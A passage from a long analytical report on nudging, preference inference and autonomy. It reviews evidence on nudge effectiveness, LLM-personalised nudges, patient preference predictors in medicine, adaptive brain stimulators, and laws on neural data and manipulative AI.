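The audits found a gap between what people do and what they say, but they cannot show which is closer to people's considered preferences. People may click by reflex, and may answer surveys as the person they would like to be. Milli and colleagues' participants judged about 20 tweets in a row, and their answers favoured their own political side, which more careful thought might have corrected.

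The values in the X study are even less like preferences about posts, because they are general aims in life. A nurse who ranks caring first may still want a feed about crime and national security. An angry reply can also express a value. Someone who cares about nature and argues with a post mocking conservation is acting on that value, but may not want more posts like it.

People can also want things from a whole feed that ratings of single posts won't reveal. In interviews and other responses described in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults distinguished posts that attract engagement from posts that an ideal feed should prioritise. They cared about the balance and diversity of the whole feed. For example, a person might reject five opposing opinions when judging them one at a time, but still object to a feed that contained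 no opposing opinions.

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* reports an experiment that compared the two kinds of preference by having one algorithm recommend what people actually wanted and another what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the content that matched their actual preferences, and enjoyed it more. But those who received recommendations based on their ideals felt better off, thought their time was better spent, and were more willing to pay for the service and use it again.

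This is better evidence for stated ideals than a survey of values alone, because people gave these verdicts after experiencing the recommendations. Relying on it still requires deciding that feeling better off counts for more than enjoyment. The verdicts are also self-reports, and people may approve of worthy reading for the same reason they said they wanted it.

Regret has a similar weakness as evidence of what someone valued when they acted, because it can depend on how things turned out. A person who sends an ex-partner a message Claude wrote and is then blocked may say the words were not their own. If the ex-partner had replied warmly, the same person might have thanked Claude for finding the right words.

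## Trials and surveys: what nudges achieve and how people feel about them

In trials of nudges, researchers decide at random who gets the nudge, so they can show what people would have done without it. Observing a feed or a chatbot can't show this about its users. Hundreds of trials suggest that nudges often change what people do, though usually by less than the published averages imply. Far fewer trials have checked whether people ended up better off.

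### The disputed average

In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 results from 212 publications and estimated the average effect of a nudge at 0.43 standard deviations. If behaviour follows a bell curve, that effect puts about 67 percent of nudged people above the average for people who were not nudged, compared with 50 percent if the nudge did nothing.

Critics replied that failed trials often go unpublished. To be statistically significant, an effect must be about 0.28 in a trial with 100 people in each group, but only about 0.03 in a trial with 10,000 in each group. If journals printed only significant successes, every published trial of the smaller size would show an effect of at least 0.28, even for a useless nudge. So when small trials show much larger effects than big ones, statisticians suspect that many failed small trials went unpublished.

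*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data using several models of how some results go unpublished, and gave most weight to the models that best predicted the data. The last column shows how strongly the data support an average effect of zero over a nonzero one.

| Type of nudge | Average before correction | Average after correction | Odds in favour of zero |
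|---|---|---|---|
| Information, such as feedback on behaviour | 0.25 | 0.00 | 34 to 1 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 9 to 1 |
| Structure, such as defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | About even |
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 | About even |

The title is a little stronger than the last row, which favours neither side. When Maier and colleagues kept only the most precise result from each study, the overall estimate rose to 0.11, with odds of about 3 to 1 in favour of an effect. The null result is clearest for nudges that provide information. Defaults and other changes to how options are arranged may still work.

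*Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026) describes a larger but still inconclusive synthesis, in which Hu and colleagues combined 14 meta-analyses covering 1,638 studies and about 30 million people. The average effect was 0.27. One correction for missing results gave 0.29, and another gave 0.004. Hu and colleagues warn that such corrections can go too far.

Individual nudges can have real effects even if the average is near zero. The blog post *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (Replication Index, 2026) points out that in Maier and colleagues' model, the true effects of different nudges have a standard deviation of about 0.3. If they follow a bell curve around 0.04, nearly half of all nudges backfire. But 91 percent of the results in the data are positive, so the model can be right only if a great many failures went unpublished. The data fit equally well with a lopsided pattern in which most nudges have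 small positive effects, a few have large ones and hardly any backfire.

The post also calculates that even in this model, the nudges that work in the intended direction have an average effect of 0.26. That number is of little use to a planner who can't tell beforehand which nudges those are. Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues conclude in a review that neither researchers nor practitioners can yet reliably predict whether a nudge will work, do nothing or backfire.

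Some of the variation comes from how the effects were measured. The largest effect in the data that Replication Index examined, 3.08, comes from a cafeteria that served bigger portions on some days. Everyone who finished the main dish got the same score, so scores on any given day varied little, which made the difference between days look enormous. Measured by calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.8. It is also debatable whether serving people more food is a nudge.

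### From journals to government offices

Corrections for missing trials rest on guesses about what is missing, which a complete record of trials makes unnecessary. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos obtained such a record from two "nudge units" that work with American federal and local government. They compared 126 of the units' trials, covering 23 million people, with trials in academic journals. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* reports that nudges in the journal trials raised the share of people doing what the designers wanted by an average of 8.7 percentage points. In the units' trials, the average increase was 1.4 points, which is 8 percent of the rate without a nudge.

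DellaVigna and Linos attributed the gap mainly to selective publication and small samples. The academic average also depended heavily on one study, in which telling shoppers that organic and ordinary bananas cost the same apparently raised the organic share from 25 to 76 percent. The researchers had not randomly assigned shoppers to the comparison group. Data Colada, a blog that checks published research, found that removing this study lowered the academic average from 8.7 to 6.4 points.

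The government trials are the best evidence that ordinary nudges work. A gain of 1.4 percentage points can be worthwhile when a letter costs almost nothing. The trials mostly tested reminders, simpler wording and similar changes to official messages, so they provide little evidence about defaults.

### People who already meant to act

Saccardo, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Nudges*, examined why similar nudges have such different effects. They assembled 123 randomised trials, 65 run by academics and 58 by a government agency, with over 20 million participants in total. Nudges tended to have smaller effects where few people would have acted without a nudge. Effects also tended to look smaller when researchers counted the behaviour wherever it happened, or over a longer period.

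Their own trials of text messages about COVID-19 vaccination show why the measure matters. In the first, with 187,134 participants, reminders increased vaccinations within four weeks by 2.8 percentage points at the hospital system that sent them. Counting vaccinations anywhere in California reduced the effect to 1.0 point. After eight weeks it was 0.05 points, which was not statistically significant.

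For every 1,000 people reminded, the hospital system gave 28 more vaccinations in the first month. About 18 of those people would otherwise have been vaccinated elsewhere that month, and nearly all of the other 10 would have been vaccinated within another month. Getting vaccinated a few weeks early is a benefit during a pandemic, but the reminders persuaded almost nobody who would otherwise have stayed unvaccinated.

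Flu vaccination shows a similar pattern. BCFG's *Does One Size Fit All for Behavioral Interventions?*, a summary from a behavioural research group, describes an online experiment and field experiments, the largest with 2.98 million pharmacy customers. Nudges that made it easier to act on an intention raised vaccination among people who had been vaccinated before, but had no significant effect on people who had skipped the vaccine the previous year. Information had more effect on that second group, but mainly on their stated intentions.

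Saccardo and colleagues conclude that there is less reason to fear that nudges override preferences if they mostly help people do what they already want to do. But nudges could appear to work better on people already likely to act partly because of arithmetic. Suppose a nudge doubles everyone's odds of acting. Someone with a 50 percent chance rises to 67 percent, a gain of 17 points, while someone with a 2 percent chance rises to about 4 percent. The second person looks much harder to nudge, even though the nudge was equally strong for both.

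### Paying more than the minimum

A trial can succeed by its own measure and leave people no better off. British regulators worried that people who pay only the minimum on their credit cards each month clear their debt very slowly. Guttman-Kenney, Adams and colleagues (2024), in *The Semblance of Success in Nudging Consumers to Pay Down Credit Card Debt*, tested a possible remedy on 40,708 people with new cards.

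People who set up automatic payments normally see three options: the minimum, a fixed sum or the full balance. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers removed the minimum from the page. Anyone who wanted to pay only the minimum could still do so by choosing a very low fixed sum.

| Outcome | Effect of hiding the option |
|---|---|
| Signing up to pay the minimum automatically | Fell from 36.9% to 9.6% |
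| Paying exactly the minimum, after seven billing cycles | Fell by 23% |
| Missing payments | Rose |
| Credit card debt | No significant change |

Many people chose fixed sums barely above the minimum. The usual minimum is 1 percent of the balance plus interest and fees. At 20 percent annual interest, that is about £27 on a balance of £1,000, so a fixed payment of £30 is about £3 more than the minimum. If the balance grows to £1,200, the minimum rises to about £32, so the fixed payment of £30 no longer makes a difference.

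Other people responded to the missing option by not setting up automatic payments at all, and some of them then forgot to pay. Those who did commit to larger automatic payments made smaller payments by hand.

The best explanation seems to be that people had no spare money. Among participants whose bank accounts the researchers could see, half had practically no cash at some point in the 90 days before opening the card, and 84 percent had been down to £500 or less. The nudge was designed as if minimum payments were a mistake, but many people may have been choosing sensibly with what they had. A lack of cash can't fully explain the result, though, since there was no robust evidence that the nudge reduced debt among people with more cash either.

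If the regulator had looked only at the sign-up page, it would have expected debt to fall by about 4.5 percent. Most research on nudges would not have shown that this estimate was wrong. Guttman-Kenney and colleagues cite a review of 174 papers on nudges, of which only 17 examined long-term effects and only 12 looked for behaviour that might cancel out the benefit. They also cite a study in which reminders helped people avoid late fees on their credit cards but led them to pay more in overdraft fees.

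Even a fall in debt would not have proved that people were better off, since they might have paid it down by going without heating. The benefit is easier to see when a nudge removes a misunderstanding that could have serious consequences. Ludwig and colleagues describe a study of New York court summonses for minor offences. In one analysis, 47 percent of recipients failed to appear, which can lead to an arrest warrant. Moving the date and place near the top of the form, a change few people would object to, reduced failures to appear by 7 percentage points.

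### Choosing one's own default

Retirement saving is the most famous success for nudges. When employers enrol workers in a pension plan unless they opt out, more workers save. Guttman-Kenney and colleagues cite evidence that automatic enrolment increases retirement savings, but also a more recent finding by Taha Choukhmane that its long-run effects are smaller than early studies suggested.

Ludwig and colleagues point out that a worker might fund the extra savings by spending less on travelling to see ageing parents, or by taking on expensive credit card debt. A worker who doesn't realise they have joined the plan will find less in their account at the end of the month, and may borrow to cover the gap. The freedom to opt out offers that worker little protection.

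In Save More Tomorrow, workers could set their own default, which put part of each future pay rise into their pension. Just over half of those who met the financial consultant chose this, while the others raised their contributions at once or declined. Under automatic enrolment, most workers would have stayed on the default, and a planner could not have told how many would have chosen it themselves.

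The consultant was also a choice architect. His software usually recommended the largest contribution the plan allowed, and he had noticed that the average worker who saw this figure "shuts down and does nothing". So he first asked each worker how willing they were to save, and limited the recommended increase to 5 percent unless they wanted to go higher. If he had started with the software's figure, many more of the same workers would probably have refused.

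The workers' choices therefore show that they wanted different things and that the scheme let them have those things, but not whether they were glad of their decisions ten years later. Still, a worker who has discussed where the money will come from is better able to judge than one who has never noticed the deduction.

### Fitting the nudge to the person

The trials so far give only partial support to the idea that personalised nudges should do better than uniform ones because people differ so much. Most of these trials measure whether personalisation moves people further in a direction the designer has already chosen.

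Maksimenko, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Enable Personalized Nudges to Promote Carbon Offsetting*, used language models to design decoys for air travellers. A decoy is an option that makes another one look better. For example, an offer to offset half of a flight's emissions for $9 makes offsetting all of them for $10 look like a bargain. They surveyed 3,495 people in five countries. Personalised decoys raised the rate of offsetting by 3 to 7 percent compared with a uniform decoy.

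Most of the improvement came from travellers who had little trust in offset programmes. This is less comfortable than the result of the vaccination trials, where nudges worked best on people who were already willing. The decoy changed sceptics' answers without giving them a reason to trust the programme more, such as evidence that it works. The answers also came from a survey, where people may be more generous than when booking a flight.

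The largest trial, reported in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2025), measured real behaviour. It enrolled 13,463 American users of Fitbit activity trackers for 60 days. One group received no messages. The others received messages from the same set of 155, with each group's content and timing chosen at random, by fixed rules based on a survey about what stopped each person from exercising, or by a reinforcement learning algorithm that adapted to each person. The table gives the differences in daily steps among the 7,711 people included in the analysis. An asterisk marks statistically significant differences.

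| Comparison | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm and no messages | +296* | +210* |
| Learning algorithm and random messages | +218* | +147 |
| Learning algorithm and survey-based messages | +238* | +135 |
| Survey-based messages and no messages | +58 | +75 |
| Random messages and no messages | +78 | +63 |

The algorithm's messages clearly worked better than no messages. But by the second month, which the researchers had chosen as their main test, their lead over random messages could have been due to chance. Messages based on what people had said in a survey about their difficulties did no better than random ones, which suggests that asking people may not be enough to personalise a nudge well.

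An extra 210 steps is about two minutes' walk, or 4 percent of what participants walked before the trial. Even the group that received no messages walked roughly 300 more steps a day in the second month than before the trial, perhaps because winter had turned to spring for many of them. People who had joined an exercise study and wore a step counter presumably wanted to walk more, so the algorithm was probably pushing them towards something they endorsed. Joining the study would not suggest that they also wanted a company to use the algorithm to sell them shoes.

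A smaller trial found a bigger effect. In *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent weekly messages to 233 students in Beijing dormitories for five weeks. All of the students received a report on their electricity and hot water use. One group received it as text, another as an image, and a third as an image with suggestions written for each student by a language model. One suggestion might be a slightly shorter shower, with the saving expressed in everyday terms.

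| Message | Electricity saved | Hot water saved |
|---|---|---|
| Text report | 14.1% | 4.3% |
| Image report | 16.0% | 11.5% |
| Image report with personalised suggestions | 32.4% | 14.1% |

The personalised group's electricity saving was statistically significant compared with both other groups, but its hot water saving was not. It used only one litre of hot water a day less than the group with the image alone. The students submitted their own meter readings, and the analysis covered 169 students for electricity and 166 for hot water.

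Every group received some feedback, so the trial can't show how much students would have saved if left alone. No group received the same kind of advice without the personalisation, so a standard leaflet suggesting that students turn off the heater might have worked as well. More broadly, in an abstract carried by New Economics Papers (2025), Adam Hardaker and colleagues report that, after adjusting for publication bias, they found no evidence that behavioural interventions to mitigate climate change are effective.

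All three experiments tested what Ludwig and colleagues call precision nudging. To test whether a system can find the right direction for each person, researchers would have to let it advise some people to do less, as the Save More Tomorrow consultant could with a worker who had no money to spare, and measure something other than steps or kilowatt-hours.

### Approval and resentment

Most people say they approve of nudges. Lucia Reisch and Cass Sunstein asked representative samples in six European countries about 15 nudges and found majority support for nearly all of them. Support was lower for subliminal messages in cinemas and for a default that would give people's money to charity unless they objected. Later surveys on other continents found especially high approval in China and South Korea. Approval was lower in Japan, as it had been in Denmark and Hungary.

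These surveys asked about policies in general. Someone can approve of healthier defaults in canteens and still resent the one in their own canteen, particularly if they think other people need the help. Answers may also depend on whether people like the goal. Someone who wants less smoking could approve of a warning without thinking about how it works.

Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein (2018) looked for resentment more directly, with online experiments in three countries. Most participants accepted hypothetical soft interventions by the government. But a substantial minority would have preferred the government just to provide information, even when the nudge would work better. Some said they would refuse an option the government promoted, although they would have chosen it if left alone. Those who objected seemed to dislike manipulation and fear that stronger measures would follow. Participants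 objected less when the nudge came from an employer.

These refusals make it harder to infer people's preferences from their responses to a nudge. Suppose a worker would happily save 8 percent of their salary, but opts out and saves nothing because the government made that rate the default. Their choice is poor evidence of how much they want to save, because it reflects what they think of the government.

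### Telling people about the nudge

The philosopher Luc Bovens suggested in 2009 that nudges "work best in the dark", which would mean that telling people about a nudge makes it less effective. Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* by pooling 117 comparisons from 23 publications, with 15,855 participants. In each comparison, some people faced a nudge and others faced the same nudge with a message disclosing it, such as a note that the default was there to encourage a certain choice.

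Disclosure did not weaken the nudges. On average it made them slightly more effective, by 0.12 standard deviations, but this estimate varied with the method used to correct for missing studies. Two corrections reduced it to about zero, while another raised it to 0.40. In the studies that also included a control group without a nudge, disclosed and undisclosed nudges worked about equally well. Some of the disclosures asked participants to help the researchers, which may have made them more willing to comply.

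Disclosing the nudge also had no significant effect, on average, on how much people felt their freedom was threatened or on their opinion of whoever had set it up. *Emotion Beyond Bias* cites related work which found that people's susceptibility to a nudge depended on whether they already wanted the option, but not on whether the nudge was disclosed.

The evidence is narrow. Of the 117 comparisons, 103 involved defaults, and only two came from field studies with real consequences. People who lose nothing by accepting a researcher's default have little reason to mind it. They might feel differently about a disclosed nudge that enrolled them in a pension, or one that an algorithm had tailored to their weaknesses.

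A company that discloses a nudge might reveal that it exists, what it is for, how it works or who is behind it. "We have preselected the green tariff to help the environment" sounds like a recommendation, and people may follow it for that reason. "We have preselected this because you rarely change settings after 10 p.m." would reveal much more, and we can infer little from the experiments on defaults about how people would react to it.

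### Why feeling autonomous is not enough

The ratings don't show why people's sense of freedom stayed the same in the disclosure experiments. A default with an easy way out may have done them no harm, or people may be poor at judging how much an influence affects them, even after being told about it.

Autonomy, as defined earlier, requires real options, the absence of control by others, and motives one endorses. People can report their motives, though not infallibly. They may not know which options somebody removed beforehand, or why the remaining ones appeared in that order. In the experiment on X, most participants noticed no effect on their experience, though the changed ranking had shifted their feelings about the other party. If researchers had asked them whether they felt free, their answers could not have reflected an influence they had missed.

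People may also mistakenly feel controlled, for example by a default that matches what they want, that they could change in ten seconds and that nobody chose with them in mind. The feeling still matters because it is unpleasant and can drive people away from a useful service. But measuring felt autonomy is different from measuring actual autonomy, and a designer who tries only to raise ratings of felt autonomy could do so by hiding the influence better.

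Suppose the pantry's manufacturer stopped delivering Doritos and told the owner that the shop had run out. The owner might choose something else and feel entirely free. Suppose instead that the owner had thought it over and set a limit of one small bag a week, and the pantry kept to it. Once the bag was empty and the shop was closed, the owner might well resent the pantry for controlling their life.

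## Case reports: acting on inferred wishes in medicine, and the law on brain data

Doctors often have to act on the wishes of someone who can no longer state them. If an unconscious patient has left no instructions, many legal systems direct a surrogate, usually a close relative, to choose what the patient would have chosen. This standard is called substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides it into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that doctors should act on the answer. A statistical model can help only with the factual question.

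### How well relatives guess

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) drew on 16 studies of 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The patients said which treatments they would want in imagined situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and their surrogates independently predicted the answers. The surrogates predicted correctly about 68 percent of the time. Surrogates the patient had chosen did no better than next of kin, and in several studies doctors did worse.

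Discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not improve surrogates' accuracy in these studies overall, but the evidence is mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate.

Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a rule that used no information about the individual patient. It predicted that people want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1 percent chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and do not want it otherwise. On a subset of the scenarios, which were probably easier than average, the rule was right 78.5 percent of the time and the surrogates were right 78.4 percent of the time.

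Two methods of predicting patients' wishes can be equally accurate but make different mistakes. Suppose 80 of 100 patients would refuse treatment in a coma and 20 would want it. A rule that always predicts refusal is right about the 80 and wrong about the 20. Relatives who are right 80 percent of the time about both groups also make 20 mistakes, but only four of those affect people who want treatment. If the people who want treatment mostly belong to one religion, most of the rule's mistakes will affect members of that religion.

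### Predicting a patient's wishes by computer

In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, which would estimate a patient's wishes from a large survey, using the answers of people of similar age, sex, religion and so on. Georg Starke, Ralf Jox and colleagues built the first working example, described in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). They used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of health and ageing to predict whether each would want doctors to attempt resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used information that hospitals would probably have on file, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences. All three models' predictions were more accurate than those of the participants' own partners.

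Large language models can also learn from a few of a patient's own decisions. Cheng, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, reports tests in which GPT-4 used some of a patient's choices between treatments to predict others. In one experiment, its accuracy rose from 53 percent after five examples to 64 percent after ten, then levelled off. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, a 2025 poster on what appears to be the same work, says the 50 cancer patients were synthetic, generated from real people's choices. Synthetic patients may follow a simpler pattern than real ones.

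| Who or what made the prediction | What they predicted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogates | Treatment wishes in 16 studies | 68% |
| Surrogates | Wishes in the easier scenarios | 78.4% |
| One rule for everybody | Wishes in the easier scenarios | 78.5% |
| Starke and colleagues' best model | Wishes about resuscitation | 70.6% |
| GPT-4, main experiments | Synthetic patients' choices of treatment | About 70% |

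The rows with different tasks are not directly comparable. The 70.6 percent is hard to judge without knowing what share of the participants wanted resuscitation. The comparison with partners is more informative because the partners faced the same question about the same people.

### A predictor trained on the patient's own words

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, begin with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman who has been in a vegetative state since her heart stopped six months earlier. She needs a feeding tube to live, and her husband and her parents disagree about whether she would want to keep it.

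A demographic predictor might indicate that most young women of S's background would refuse. Earp and colleagues propose a personalised version, the P4, a language model further trained on S's own emails, health records, questionnaire answers or past choices. It might predict that S herself would want to continue. It would also estimate how sure she would be and how she would want others to make the decision.

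The difference matters for the counterfactual test because a demographic predictor gives the same answer for two women of the same age and background who want opposite things. The P4 could distinguish them, but only if their writing reflects the difference and the model detects it. Starke and Jox warn that it might instead repeat whichever view was most common in the text used to train the original language model. The "digital twins" of survey respondents give some support to this worry, since they were no more accurate with detailed personal data than with demographic details.

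The P4 was only an idea in 2024, but NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a version under development in Singapore. It would learn a person's priorities by asking them about imagined situations while they can still answer.

Nobody will be able to check such a system fully. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) points out that a patient who dies cannot confirm the prediction, and one who recovers may have changed their mind because of the illness. Researchers can compare predictions with what healthy people say about imagined situations, but people may choose differently when the situation is real.

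### Whether a correct guess respects the patient

Suppose the P4 correctly predicts that S would keep the feeding tube. She gets what she would have chosen without having chosen it. Philosophers such as Stephen John and Nathaniel Sharadin argue that respecting a patient's autonomy takes more than an accurate prediction. On a strong version of this view, the decision should rest only on reasons the patient would have considered, and "most women of your age refuse" is unlikely to be one of them. Another critic, Mainz, adds that patients may care how others work out their wishes. For example, someone might not want a program to read their old social media posts to decide whether they live.

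The main reply is that relatives also guess what a patient would want. Earp and colleagues imagine a family that knows Grandpa would refuse treatment in a coma if his chance of a full mental recovery were below 25 percent, but has no idea why. Few people would say the family disrespects him by acting on this. If the family doesn't need to understand his reasons, it seems unfair to demand that a machine understand them.

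This reply shows that a predictor may be no worse than a relative in one respect, but not that either lets the patient decide. In Enoch's terms, an accurate guess by anyone can give the patient nonalienation, but sovereignty requires that the patient had a say in who or what would make the guess. People can appoint a relative in advance, and Earp and colleagues would let them accept or decline a P4 in advance too.

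*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made medical decisions for a patient. Twenty-one supported the idea of a predictor. The other five would not use one because they had based their decision on what was best for the patient rather than on what the patient would have chosen. A major theme was that surrogates should determine how to make the decision, whatever the patient would have preferred. Patients may see this differently. Earp and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.8 percent of respondents still gave priority to their family's involvement after learning that relatives often don't know what patients want.

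Ballantyne and Style suggest using the P4 to draft an advance directive, a statement of a person's wishes about future treatment, for the person to correct and sign while they are well. This use avoids much of the objection, since the person could fix a wrong guess with a few minutes of editing. They might still accept a confidently worded draft without much thought, so the program would need to show which guesses were uncertain.

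### Brain stimulators that adjust themselves

Some devices act on a patient's brain without waiting for a decision. In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that deliver small electrical pulses, most often to treat Parkinson's disease. Older devices stimulate at a steady level. Adaptive ones also record brain activity, including beta waves, rhythms of roughly 13 to 30 cycles a second that tend to be stronger when a patient is stiff and slow. The device raises the current when these waves strengthen and lowers it when they weaken, within limits set by a clinician. American regulators approved such a system for Parkinson's disease in 2025.

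The device responds to a symptom rather than to the patient's wishes. Stimulation can slur speech, so a patient about to give a wedding toast might prefer to be stiff but clearly understood for ten minutes. Their beta waves contain no information about the toast, so they will get the same stimulation whichever they prefer, unless they can turn the current down.

Much of what patients have said in interviews concerns related devices. Frederic Gilbert and colleagues interviewed six people with epilepsy whose implants warned them of coming seizures but did not stimulate the brain. Some felt more confident and in control of their lives, while others were distressed and felt they had lost control. One woman came to regard the implant as part of herself and felt she had lost part of who she was when she had to give it up.

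In 2016 Eran Klein and colleagues published interviews in which they asked 15 people with ordinary stimulators for depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder about future devices that would adjust themselves. The main subjects included control over the device, and also authenticity, since some participants already wondered how much of what they felt was their own.

These samples are far too small to show how common each reaction is. The doubts about identity are easier to understand for depression than for Parkinson's disease. A Parkinson's patient can judge whether a tremor has stopped without relying on their mood, but someone with a stimulator for depression has to judge the device partly by how they feel, which the device alters. They may well be right that they are better off, as most people who recover from depression would agree, but their approval is weaker evidence than approval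 from someone whose mood the device had not changed.

Katrina Muñoz and colleagues (2020) interviewed 23 researchers who worked on trials of adaptive stimulators. Ninety-one percent raised the privacy or security of brain data, 57 percent raised patients' autonomy and control, and 30 percent raised personality or identity. Lawmakers have also focused on the data.

### Rules on collecting brain data

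Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Guido Girardi, a doctor and former senator, then bought an EEG headset from Emotiv, a San Francisco company. José M. Muñoz, who contributed to a legal brief on Girardi's side, describes the case in The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026). Girardi chose the free licence, which did not give him access to his own recordings. Emotiv kept users' recordings in its cloud even after they deleted their accounts, and its privacy policy allowed it to share his for purposes he had never specifically approved.

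In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ruled that Emotiv had violated Girardi's constitutional rights and ordered it to delete his data. It was the first ruling of its kind against a consumer neurotechnology company. The court ruled for Girardi even though he had accepted the privacy policy. He did not have to show that anyone had used the recordings to work out what he wanted or to influence him.

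Colorado became the first US state to add neural data to the sensitive information that its privacy law protects, and California followed (Browning, 2025, *On the Same Wavelength*). State definitions of neural data differ. Colorado's law covers neural data only if a company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify people, so it might not cover a headset that detected a liking for Doritos but did nothing to identify the wearer. California's definition excludes anything inferred from non-neural information. Connecticut's covers only data from the central nervous system, so it would exclude the signals a wristband reads from nerves in the arm.

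The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law to fill these gaps. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, which may include the misuse of neural data, but Antonopoulos, in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*, notes that the agency must judge unfairness and deception case by case.

International bodies have mostly issued advice. UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, adopted in 2025, sets a common standard for governments and stresses informed consent, but imposes no enforceable bans. Stanford Law School's *Who owns digital thoughts* (2026) points out that relying on consent has a weakness, because people may not understand what a company can infer about their minds from the data they agree to share. Employees may also find it hard to refuse a headset their employer wants them to wear.

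Refusal is harder still in the justice system, where the use of neurotechnology is the subject of an August 2026 report to the General Assembly (A/81/351) by the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres. According to Inside BCI (2026), he recommends that states prohibit its compulsory or coercive use, including lie detection and any decoder that supposedly reads thoughts or intentions. Police in India have used one such test since the 2000s, playing statements about a crime to suspects who wear an EEG headset. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2010 against forcing people to take a related test, though suspects may still consent to one. Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026) also reports his warning that governments could obtain recordings from gaming or wellness headsets and use them as evidence. His recommendations do not bind governments.

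The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a paper on neurodata governance in October 2026. The paper draws on a study of 16 companies in six countries, according to LaCasse's *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues*. The companies distinguished physiological data from "inferred data", such as an AI model's conclusion about someone's emotions. OECD analysts argued against a single set of rules for all neurotechnology, because companies collect and use the data in such different ways. Jared Genser, a lawyer for the Neurorights Foundation, was struck that the companies reported dealing with medical device regulators but hardly ever with data protection authorities.

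### Rules on steering people

A company can obey every rule on collecting brain data and still use what it knows to steer people. The European Union's AI Act deals with some kinds of steering directly. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if all of the following hold:

- The technique aims to distort a person's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
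- The person therefore makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Both bans apply wherever the information came from, so a company cannot avoid them by using clicks instead of brain signals.

The conditions are hard to meet, however. The smart pantry would probably be legal even though its owner regrets the result, since it hides nothing and only restocks what the owner eats. Someone challenging a system also has to show what they would have done without it, which is as hard for a court to establish as for a researcher. Reordering feeds on X produced a small shift in partisan feeling, which might matter across an electorate but would be hard to call significant harm to any one reader.

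The European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission, issued a statement in September 2026 on systems that read brain activity, infer a mental state, adjust what they do and read the response (Ethics Advice Mechanism, *Governing neuro-AI*). The group wants governments to look beyond single techniques and single users, and argues that regulators should treat the devices, models, cloud services and business practices behind such a system as one infrastructure. It concedes that many of the abilities it worries about are still unevenly developed, which fits the laboratory results on decoders. An approach this broad might catch gradual influence that the AI Act misses, but it is much harder to turn into an enforceable court order than a demand to delete one man's recordings.

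### Whether brain data needs its own law

The legal scholar Daniel Solove thinks that laws on neural data start from too narrow an idea of what reveals the mind. In *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* (2026), he calls such laws necessary but far from sufficient. Some of their definitions leave out the peripheral nervous system, but he argues that correcting them would not be enough, because companies can learn so much about people's mental lives from other data. In a second essay from the same month, *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* (2026), he extends the point to privacy law in general. Many laws give extra protection to sensitive data, but AI can infer sensitive facts from combinations of ordinary data, so it becomes nearly impossible to say which data are sensitive.

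Knutson and colleagues' experiment supports him, because shoppers' own reports predicted their purchases far better than their brain signals did. The smart pantry detected its owner's weakness by counting bags.

Others think brain data does present special dangers. *Neural Data and Mental Privacy* argues that the unique features of brain data create risks that other mind-reading technologies do not. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste, in *Mental privacy*, point to implants that can already translate neural signals into speech or intended movements. People can also keep an opinion to themselves or stop clicking, but they can't stop their brains from producing signals while they wear a headset. Genser would from the outset protect both neural data and the inferences drawn from it, which partly answers Solove's objection.

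José Muñoz wants the law to regulate neurodata by how it is used, regardless of its source, partly so that basic research can continue. Such a rule could treat an inference about someone's cravings the same way whether it came from an EEG recording or a shopping list. It would be harder to enforce, because an inspector can more easily check whether a company holds a recording than find out what the company has done with it. The Chilean court, for example, could order Emotiv to delete Girardi's data without first finding out what the company planned to do with it.

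## Philosophical argument: does nudging that predicts choices undermine autonomy?

The smart pantry is probably legal, so its owner's complaint is mainly moral. Perfect predictions would not remove the complaint, because the pantry would still be making the owner's decisions.

### The defence of nudging

Thaler and Sunstein defend nudging by arguing that a cafeteria has to put its food somewhere, so the planner may as well choose an arrangement that helps customers by their own standards and leaves every option within easy reach.

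Asking everybody to decide for themselves is not neutral either. Sunstein points out in *Forcing People to Choose Is Paternalistic* that people often don't want to choose, and that making them choose overrides their wishes and uses up their limited attention. Few owners would want a pantry that required a decision about every tin of tomatoes.

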